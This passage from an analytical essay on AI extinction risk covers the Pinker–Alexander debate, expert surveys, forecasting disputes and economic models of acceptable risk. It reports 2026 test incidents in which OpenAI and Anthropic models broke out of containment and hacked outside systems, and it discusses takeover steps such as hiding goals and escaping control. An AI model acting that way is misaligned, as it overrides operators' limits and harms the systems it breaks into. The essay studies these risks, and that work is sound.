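The ozone warning holds up much better. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. Other scientists could test each step, and they found CFCs in the air and chlorine compounds in the stratosphere. In 1985 British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, worse than anyone had predicted. Governments agreed in 1987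 to cut CFC production by about half, then tightened the limits as the evidence and the substitutes improved. DuPont, the largest producer, had spent years calling the theory unproven. But it had promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, and in 1988, after a major scientific review, it announced that it would stop.

The warning about the Year 2000 bug rested on a known fault. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Some failed early when they had to handle later dates, which gave engineers real faults to study. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January, and many people wrongly concluded that the warning had been a hoax. In Sheffield, the bug caused a hospital computer to give more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of Down's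 syndrome. But countries that started late and spent far less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. The evidence supported a large repair programme, though probably not all of the spending, and it never supported the predictions that society would collapse.

When no harm follows a precaution, investigators therefore have to compare that outcome with what would have happened without the precaution. The best guide is places that skipped it, as Italy did. Failing that, they can check whether the precaution interrupted a step leading to the harm. Chlorine in the stratosphere peaked in the 1990s and then declined, as expected if the cuts in CFCs were working. An AI company that adds a safeguard and has no accident should look for the same kind of evidence, such as a record of what the safeguard blocked.

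### The Pinker–Alexander exchange

In the autumn of 2026 Pinker argued about the risk of human extinction from AI with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*. On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Six days later, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that debates reward showmanship, but he still called most doom scenarios "preposterous". Alexander replied at length on 6 October, and Pinker answered on 23 November.

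The first disagreement is about intelligence. Pinker objects to treating it as a single quantity that can be extended from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that the argument does not need so strong a claim. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, later models will be more intelligent still, and nobody has a good reason to think that progress will stop just short of human ability. Alexander adds that the models best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, much as mental abilities are correlated in people and, according to several studies, in other animals.

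Alexander also lists Pinker's earlier doubts about AI progress. In 2022 Pinker guessed that larger models would keep failing at simple problems, such as adding one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do that, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Alexander clearly has the stronger argument here. Reassurances based on what AI cannot do need to be checked against every new generation of models. But Pinker is still right that even a brilliant system would have to experiment to find out whether a new weapon works, and that takes time, equipment and materials that people might notice.

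They also disagree about motives. Pinker thinks that doom scenarios project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines, and that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. The usual reply is that a system without that wish might still resist people to finish its task, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. It explains how an indifferent machine could be dangerous, but not how likely developers are to build one that would resist people.

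In the November essay, Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, turns to Alexander's estimate that AI has between a one-in-five and a one-in-three chance of wiping out humanity. Pinker lists six things that would all have to happen:

1. Developers build a superhuman AI that can invent extraordinary weapons.
2. It forms the goal, or a subgoal, of killing everyone.
3. It hides this from its developers and escapes their control.
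4. It gets the physical means to kill more than eight billion people.
5. It overcomes governments, armies, health services, other AI systems and everyone who wants to live.
6. It carries out the plan without a fatal mistake.

For the whole six-step chain to have a probability of 30%, each step needs a probability of about 82% (0.82⁶ ≈ 0.30). If each step has a probability of 50%, the chain's probability is 1.6%. Pinker made the same basic complaint about arguments that pile up "one dubious assumption after another", in a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023).

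Multiplying the probabilities is correct, but the steps are not independent, so each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. An AI that can invent extraordinary weapons and evade its makers would find the remaining steps much easier. If the first three steps have a probability of 60% each and the last three 95% each, the result is about 19%. Pinker's first step also describes only one kind of weapon, while the total risk includes every other route to the same outcome. The chain is still a useful challenge, because anyone who estimates 30% has to be fairly confident about every step and should be able to explain why.

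Dates are also a problem here. Pinker says that Alexander has given no date for extinction, then notes that *AI 2027* treated 2027 as the most likely year, about six weeks away. But the passage that opens Pinker's essay puts the killing in mid-2030.

Robbins (2026), in the satirical review *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, points out that Alexander and Pinker both think AI is dangerous and needs regulation. Pinker's safeguards include making companies liable for harm, and Alexander wants limits on computing power. But Pinker dismisses extinction estimates as "moods with decimal points" and is reassured that AI depends on chips and electricity that people supply, while Alexander expects people to hand over that control. Since both see a danger, they should both accept safeguards with small drawbacks. The extinction estimate matters mostly for safeguards with large drawbacks, and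 neither writer has evidence that could settle whether it should be 2% or 30%.

### Three objections to worrying about extinction

Many critics reject extinction warnings without disputing how likely extinction is. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstructed three of these critics' arguments from newspapers, blogs and interviews, and found all three too weak to justify ignoring the risk. One of the seven philosophers and social scientists who wrote the paper works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, but readers can check the reasoning themselves.

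The distraction argument is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as misinformation, bias and loss of privacy. Its supporters claim that this talk attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to the future. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball goes further and calls extinction a story the AI industry has imposed.

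Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each of these effects exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it really distracts anyone. Investment in generative AI did soar, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than extinction talk. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills against deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, the opposite of what the argument predicts. Interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while extinction was in the news. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs, and their evidence predates the much louder warnings of 2026. Even if the argument is right, it shows only that the warnings do some harm, and they could still be true.

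According to the argument from human frailty, AI is dangerous only when people are careless, foolish or malicious. Since we already have good reasons to deal with those failings, the argument goes, we have little need to study AI takeovers as well. Swoboda and colleagues answer that we can do both, and may have to study takeovers to learn which failings matter most. They also see a dilemma in what "frailty" means. If it means particular faults, some disasters might happen without them, for instance when separate teams each do reasonable work that becomes dangerous in combination. If it covers every decision that turns out badly, the argument is true of all technology and doesn't help us decide what to do.

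According to the checkpoints argument, the most substantial of the three, a dangerous superintelligence is possible, but people will have several chances to stop it. They can decide not to build it, keep it away from weapons, retain control of the energy and chips it needs, or switch it off. Pinker's version, from 2018, is "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice that an AI was trying to exterminate them and then turn off the computers, though he has since become more worried.

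Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would fail because a superintelligence could break into the systems it needed, manipulate people and copy itself elsewhere before anyone reached the switch. They define a superintelligence as something that greatly outperforms people at nearly everything, including persuasion and planning, so it beats human safeguards almost by definition, which makes their argument less decisive. The real disagreement is over whether developers would get there in one jump or would first see weaker systems try and fail. The checkpoints are much more useful if there are many such failures.

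The authors prefer a checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence, but this depends on people recognising a dangerous model in advance and all competitors agreeing to stop. New abilities often surprise developers, and no leading company joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023. The argument is therefore a good reason to create and test checkpoints, but not to assume that they already exist.

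### Pascal's mugging

Another objection is that AI warnings resemble Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks you for £10 and promises to use magic to pay you back an enormous sum. If you put the chance that this is true at one in a trillion and the stranger promises £20 trillion, the expected payment is £20, so handing over the money looks like a good deal. However sceptical you are, the stranger can always promise more. Your reasoning has gone wrong if a tiny probability of a vast gain or loss dictates every choice.

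The charge of Pascal's mugging is fair when a case for precaution would reach the same conclusion however small the probability of harm, but it fails when the probability isn't tiny. Although Hubinger's 10% may be far too high, it isn't that small. People reasonably insure their homes against fires, which strike far fewer than one home in a hundred each year.

The mathematician Gowers (2026), who was asked to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, gives a more difficult case in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The arithmetic is right for a population of eight billion, but nobody can measure whether one institute lowers the risk by one part in a thousand or one in a trillion, and the expected number of lives saved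 changes in proportion.

One check is to count only people now alive and see how wrong the estimate can be before the conclusion changes. Suppose a $1 billion programme lowers the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. That saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. If the true effect is ten times smaller, the programme is still worthwhile, because $12,500 a life is far below the $10 million or more that US agencies commonly count as the value of saving one. If the effect is one in a trillion, the cost is $125 billion a life. The programme then looks worthwhile only if trillions of future people are counted, and the charge of Pascal's mugging is justified.

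The same check applies to arguments for speed. Someone who opposes a short safety delay because it might deprive trillions of future people of a better life is also multiplying a guess by an enormous number.

### The test incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, internal-only model could hack. It meant to keep the tests cut off from the internet, and it had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models got past the controls and broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure, then into systems at Hugging Face. The internal model did most of this. OpenAI calls the incident an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

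Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part but found it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously" (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*).

Between the end of July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own, in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The human error was more direct than at OpenAI, since Anthropic's models did not have to break out of anything to reach the internet.

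These incidents are good evidence for the early part of a path to loss of control. Capable models did serious things that their operators had not intended, with no person directing each step. Pursuing a task with too little regard for its limits was enough to cause this, even without hostile goals, which is roughly what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. It happened at two leading companies, so it is unlikely to be one firm's bad luck. There were also earlier signs at OpenAI, where agents began communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in early July.

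But the operators could still step in, so this was not a full loss of control. OpenAI detected the behaviour, investigated and began to tighten its defences. OpenAI's explanation doesn't require the models to have had a long-term plan or wanted to harm people. Being able to break into computers is also far from being able to kill everyone. Like many reports, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) uses the phrase "went rogue". That phrase suggests a rebellion, but the models were still trying to do what OpenAI had asked.

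OpenAI also offers the reassurance that the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. That may be true, and it would make a similar attack by an ordinary customer's agent less likely. But the claim is about a hypothetical case and comes from the company responsible. It also doesn't cover internal tests like this one, which ran with some safeguards switched off.

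The more surprising the incidents would be if AI were going to stay manageable, the more they should raise an estimate of the risk. Suppose someone puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 5%. They think incidents like these had an 80% chance of happening by now if AI is heading for that outcome, and a 40% chance if it isn't, because careless testing alone could cause them. The evidence then doubles the odds from 1:19 to 2:19, which raises the estimate to about 9.5%. These inputs are invented, but they show how a reasonable person could become noticeably more worried without concluding that disaster is likely.

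*OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". As a warning about how companies contain and monitor their own models, the episode easily passes all six questions. It justifies stricter isolation of tests, closer monitoring of agents, prompt disclosure and outside checks on whether the new controls work. OpenAI has promised the first two, along with a more centralised response to incidents. The case for halting AI development needs other evidence, chiefly about whether much more capable models would also resist correction.

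## Estimating the risk when experts disagree

Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from nearly zero to near certainty. Much of that spread is real disagreement, but some arises because people answered different questions.

### What a stated probability refers to

Two estimates are comparable only if they cover the same event, by the same date, under the same condition. Surveys often differ on the event. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes a future where machines run everything and nobody dies. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, asks about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which could leave most people alive. The same person could reasonably give 10% for one and 2% for the other.

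The date changes an estimate's meaning just as much, and without one nobody can work out the annual risk. A 10% chance within a decade is about 1% a year, but a 10% chance spread evenly between now and 2100 is about 0.14% a year.

People most often forget what a forecast assumes about how quickly AI will advance and whether people will take precautions. In a comment on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, a reader gives the example of a large asteroid heading for Earth. People would try to deflect it, so a forecast that counts on their success gives a low probability of impact. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that nobody needs to deflect the asteroid. The commenter doubts that anyone can define a "no precautions" baseline for AI, because companies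 make their systems controllable partly to please customers. That is a real difficulty, but a regulator deciding on one measure only has to imagine the world without that measure.

Some figures look like probabilities but mean something else. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported a 23% figure for rapid AI progress by 2030, but it had asked experts what share of its panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched what had happened. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording after readers objected. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that people inside an AI lab may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear a safety alarm of the kind that would ground an aircraft.

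### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts. Each participant who was asked about extinction saw one of three questions. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, with no time limit. The median of 1,321 answers was 5%. The second added "within the next 100 years", and the median was again 5%. The third asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median of 661 answers was 10%.

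That last result is inconsistent as a set of probabilities, because losing control is one way for AI to cause extinction and can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but adding a few words doubled the median, as it did in AI Impacts' 2022 survey. The effect of the wording fits a suspicion raised by a contributor to *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* that most machine-learning researchers have no settled probability in mind and just supply a number when a survey requires one.

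The choice between mean and median also matters. The mean answer to the first question was 16.2%, over three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures.

Critics have objected to the survey's framing and to its funders' links to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts approached responded, and nobody knows how the rest would have answered.

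Samples can skew results far more than this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of an event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a version of the first question. The median answer fell between 40% and 60%. The organisers had added an "unimpeded" condition to the question, and AI had advanced since 2023, which may explain part of the high figure, but they also note that people who attend such an event are not typical.

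### Superforecasters and specialists

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 specialists in various risks and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events such as elections and wars. For months, the participants made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. The AI specialists' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%. A quarter of them said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them said 1% or less. Few people in either group changed their minds, although the organisers paid for successful persuasion.

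The institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Both groups worked together to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would shift their views the most. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one percentage point.

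The sceptics and the worried group were much closer on the distant future, putting the chance that AI would do humanity severe harm over the next thousand years at 30% and 40% respectively. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI, which would explain why evidence about AI changed people's views so little.

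### The surveys of 2025 and 2026

The institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which started with 339 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy. In May and June 2026 it asked them for the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
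|---|---|---|---|
| **If AI progress is slow to 2030** | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| **If AI progress is rapid to 2030** | 1% | 5% | 10% |

AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, but in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. Asking about the two scenarios separately lets the institute distinguish an expert who expects slow progress from one who expects rapid progress to go well. The experts also disagreed in their written reasons, where some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Those experts gave low estimates partly because they assumed precautions that don't exist yet.

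The panel also forecast a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public gave it 35%. So superforecasters thought serious harm from AI was likely. In 2022 they doubted that such harm would go as far as extinction, where the evidence is thinnest.

A later version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026, users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave a mean estimate of 5% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100, about three percentage points of it due to AI. Their figure was lower than the one the LEAP experts gave for the rapid scenario about two months later. But the two results may not conflict, because near-extinction is far worse than losing a tenth of the population, and the Metaculus question doesn't assume rapid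 progress.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a very different survey that reached the news in April 2026, covered more than 4,000 AI researchers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam), one of the team describes sorting 3,718 answers to the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk got 3.4%, less than hype at 5.1%, and another 4.0% named alignment and control.

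In the survey that *Nature* covered under the headline "AI doom warnings are getting louder. Are they realistic?", 3% of researchers named existential risk first. That is not the probability they give it or the share who worry about it. A researcher who puts extinction at 10% may still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. The figure therefore doesn't support the title of Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), which recounts the *Nature* coverage, or its conclusion that the public debate is "badly miscalibrated". Karanam does not claim that the answers have predictive power. AI Impacts, whose own survey the new one seemed to contradict, objects in its *FAQ* that only about 4% of the researchers approached had responded. The survey is still good evidence that extinction is not most researchers' main concern.

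Experts also disagree about what the main concern should be. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose, from a list of 24 risks, the three that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

Familiarity with AI safety research may explain some of the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, found that they fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The experts who knew least about AI safety research were the least concerned. A single survey can't show whether the arguments persuade people who study them or whether only people who are already worried study them.

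### The case against using these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all such estimates. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction by AI.

Forecasters can't estimate the risk of an AI takeover by counting similar cases, as insurers do with car accidents, because nothing sufficiently similar has happened. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but forecasters can't infer from either whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Deaths that AI has already caused don't help much either. As titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, a trend drawn from them would describe today's systems, whereas the worry is about later ones.

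The forecaster can also calculate the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can work out how often a huge one should strike. But AI risk depends on future inventions and how governments react, which nobody has equations for.

The remaining basis for an estimate is judgment, backed by a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record can't show whether someone overestimates the probability of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, one of whom reports it exactly while the other never goes below 1%. The second would put a one-in-a-million danger at one in a hundred. Yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the first score better under the logarithmic scoring rule, and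 about a trillion under the other common rule, the Brier score. By the same scaling, even a forecaster who never went below 10% could go undetected for something like ten thousand forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also encourages unsure forecasters to guess high, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible if it then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict freedom have to justify their numbers. Someone who puts the burden of proof on developers instead would look for those reasons first.

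The usual reply is that refusing to give a number still implies one. If the break-even probability for a precaution is 1%, a government that rejects the precaution is acting as if the risk were below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor also imply an estimate when they write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" existential risk. A reader commenting on their essay objects that they can't be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader asks whether policies shouldn't also do good if the risk is high.

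In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) adds that stated probabilities let readers see who is regularly right about AI progress. Hickman works for Metaculus and so has a stake in forecasting, but the point is sound within limits. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that people can usefully forecast milestones such as benchmark scores, but they object to treating success at forecasting milestones as grounds for forecasting extinction.

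Both sides are partly right. Any decision about the risk implies a probability, but that doesn't make the probability well founded. Existing estimates are much too rough for a decision that depends on whether the risk is 1% or 3%, though they may be good enough for one that would be the same at 0.5% and at 20%.

### Who was right about AI progress

Forecasts of AI's abilities can be checked within a few years, unlike forecasts of extinction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of these forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Anyone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

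Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. They reached 94% in September 2026. The worst miss was in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, in which more than a thousand researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem of the kind that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one such problem, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026.

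Even so, some people expected faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. Todd estimates 70% to 90% and counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, although most readers had thought it extreme.

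The 2022 tournament supports the same conclusion. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, while the specialists gave them 24.6%. This comparison favors anyone who gives high probabilities to everything, because it leaves out the advances that didn't happen. But together with Todd's results, it makes a strong case that superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and it weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to trust them over AI experts if we trust anyone.

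This only partly supports the specialists' view of catastrophe. In the LEAP forecasts, the risk by 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, so anyone who gave a low estimate because they expected slow progress ought to raise it. Someone whose estimate was low because they expect people to keep control of very capable systems has much less reason to, since that prediction can't be checked yet.

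Todd's own results also show that consequences don't automatically follow from capabilities. Most forecasters, Todd included, expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right even though the models improved much faster than they had predicted. Whatever slowed the economic effects might also slow a catastrophe, but it might not, since a catastrophe doesn't require thousands of businesses to change how they work.

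Better forecasters may not settle the matter either. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but researchers still have to find out how that skill declines on unusual ones. LEAP's smaller event would be an early test of how well experts and superforecasters judge harm rather than benchmarks, though it would not test their judgment about extinction. Both groups thought that if the event happens by 2050, there is a one-in-four chance it happens by 2031.

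### Using a range

A regulator can often decide without settling any of this. *The Economics of p(doom)* turns the usual question round and asks what probability of doom a well-meaning planner would tolerate in exchange for faster growth. The same idea works for a single precaution:

1. Fix the event, the date and the condition, including that the precaution is absent.
2. Collect estimates that answer that question, and use their range.
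3. Work out the break-even probability, *F* / (*F* + *M*), from the harm of a false alarm and the harm of a missed danger.
4. If the whole range is above it, take the precaution. If the whole range is below it, don't. Put more work into the estimate only if the range falls on both sides.

A single average is enough in principle, because expected losses depend only on the average probability, but that average depends heavily on how much weight the most worried people get. If the break-even probability is 10%, the same answers to AI Impacts' survey support allowing development when summarised by their median (5%) and restricting it when summarised by their mean (16.2%). In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI and warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude.

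Suppose a government is considering three measures against an AI catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. It starts from LEAP's medians of 2% and 10%, and widens the range to 0.5% to 20% because individual experts differ. The losses below are invented. One unit is the loss from a three-month delay for outside testing, and the catastrophe is a loss of 10,000 units. *M* is only the part of that loss each measure would be expected to prevent.

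| Measure | *F* | Share of harm prevented | *M* | Break-even probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months of outside testing | 1 | 5% | 500 | 0.2% | Adopt |
| Five-year halt | 400 | 50% | 5,000 | 7.4% | Unsettled |
| Permanent ban | 5,000 | 60% | 6,000 | 45% | Reject |

If the government accepts the losses in the table, it can require the testing and reject the ban without finding out who is right about the risk. It needs the risk estimate only to decide on the halt.

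The pace of AI progress is probably the most useful thing to investigate for the halt. If the government accepts LEAP's medians and considers only the slow and rapid scenarios, the overall risk reaches 7.4% when the probability of the rapid scenario is about 68%. The government can't use the institute's 23% figure for that probability, because it measured something else, but it can look at evidence such as METR's time horizons and Todd's scoring. Judging the pace of progress from such evidence is far easier than estimating the chance of extinction directly.

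The calculation should also include the larger benefits that rapid progress would bring and a halt would sacrifice. If these doubled *F* to 800, the break-even probability would rise to about 14%, and the halt would not be worthwhile even at the 10% risk that the median expert gives for the rapid scenario.

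## Weighing the risk of catastrophe against the cost of delay

The verdict on the five-year halt depended on the invented losses in the last table. Economists and philosophers have tried to do better with models that measure the benefits of advanced AI and the danger of extinction in the same units. Depending on the model, the largest extinction risk worth accepting ranges from about 2% to 97%. The spread comes mostly from assumptions about how much people gain from extra wealth and extra years of life, and has little to do with how dangerous AI is.

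### Growth against extinction

The economist Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. The figures here come from Jones's 2023 working paper of the same name. In its simplest model, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but each year of use brings a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run the AI. Another year is worthwhile as long as

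*g* > *δ* × *v*

Here *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 for the United States today, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, society should continue with AI until *v* reaches 10. If the risk is 2%, the limit is 5, and society should never start because *v* is already above that.

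As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. It rises faster when extra consumption loses its value more quickly, which economists measure with γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and *v* = 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today's. Consumption must then grow about 55-fold for *v* to reach 10, which takes 40 years and carries about a 33% chance of extinction along the way. When γ is 2, *v* = 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%. That takes four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%.

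The drop is so sharp because well-being has a ceiling when γ is 2. It equals 7 − 1/*c*, so it is 6 today and can never pass 7. Even unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better, which is a poor reason to risk everyone's life.

In Jones's fuller model, AI can also save lives. Society either adopts AI and faces a one-time, immediate risk of extinction, or continues with ordinary growth of 2%. The table shows the largest risk worth accepting.

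| How quickly extra consumption loses value | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slowly (γ = 1.01)** | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| **Quickly (γ = 2)** | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| **Very quickly (γ = 3)** | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Unlike extra consumption, extra years of life become more valuable as people get richer, and the loss from extinction is also measured in years of life. If γ is 2 or more, wealth alone justifies accepting only a small risk, and the case for accepting a large one depends on medical progress.

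Jones favours values of γ above 1, as many economists do. At 1 or below, society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for unlimited consumption, which Jones finds unappealing. But the economist Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, cites estimates of how the value of life rises with income, and these imply a γ of only 0.3 to 0.8. Values that low would make the acceptable risk even higher than in the top row. However, the estimates describe people at today's incomes and may not hold for someone fifty times richer.

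Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves the death rate alone, because extinction then destroys a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so longer lives mean a permanently larger population. In a simpler example, if the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long, twice as many are alive at any time. Someone who wants to maximise total well-being should accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to double lifespans in this way. Many people would take that as a reason to doubt the goal of maximising total well-being.

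These models don't include waiting until AI is safer, though Jones notes that waiting may be the best option. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds pauses to Jones's model. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the results. With the corrected code, a pause is best in some cases.

### What safety is worth in money

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes AI development as given and asks how much to invest in making it safer. At the $10 million or so that US agencies count for each life saved, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth

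$10 million × 1% = $100,000 per person

That is more than a year's GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, it comes to about 6% of income a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high, so Jones infers that a similar effort could be worthwhile.

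The comparison with Covid is only suggestive, as Jones admits, because nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount to give up. Lashkari adds that Covid was plainly killing people and the costs of stopping it were well defined, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what spending would achieve. Climate change may be a closer parallel, although its trends are easier to predict than AI's. The United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on preventing it.

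The $100,000 is also the value of removing the whole risk, which no programme could promise. Jones's full model therefore assumes that:

- the risk of extinction is 1% over a decade if nobody spends anything;
- spending can remove at most half of that risk;
- one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.

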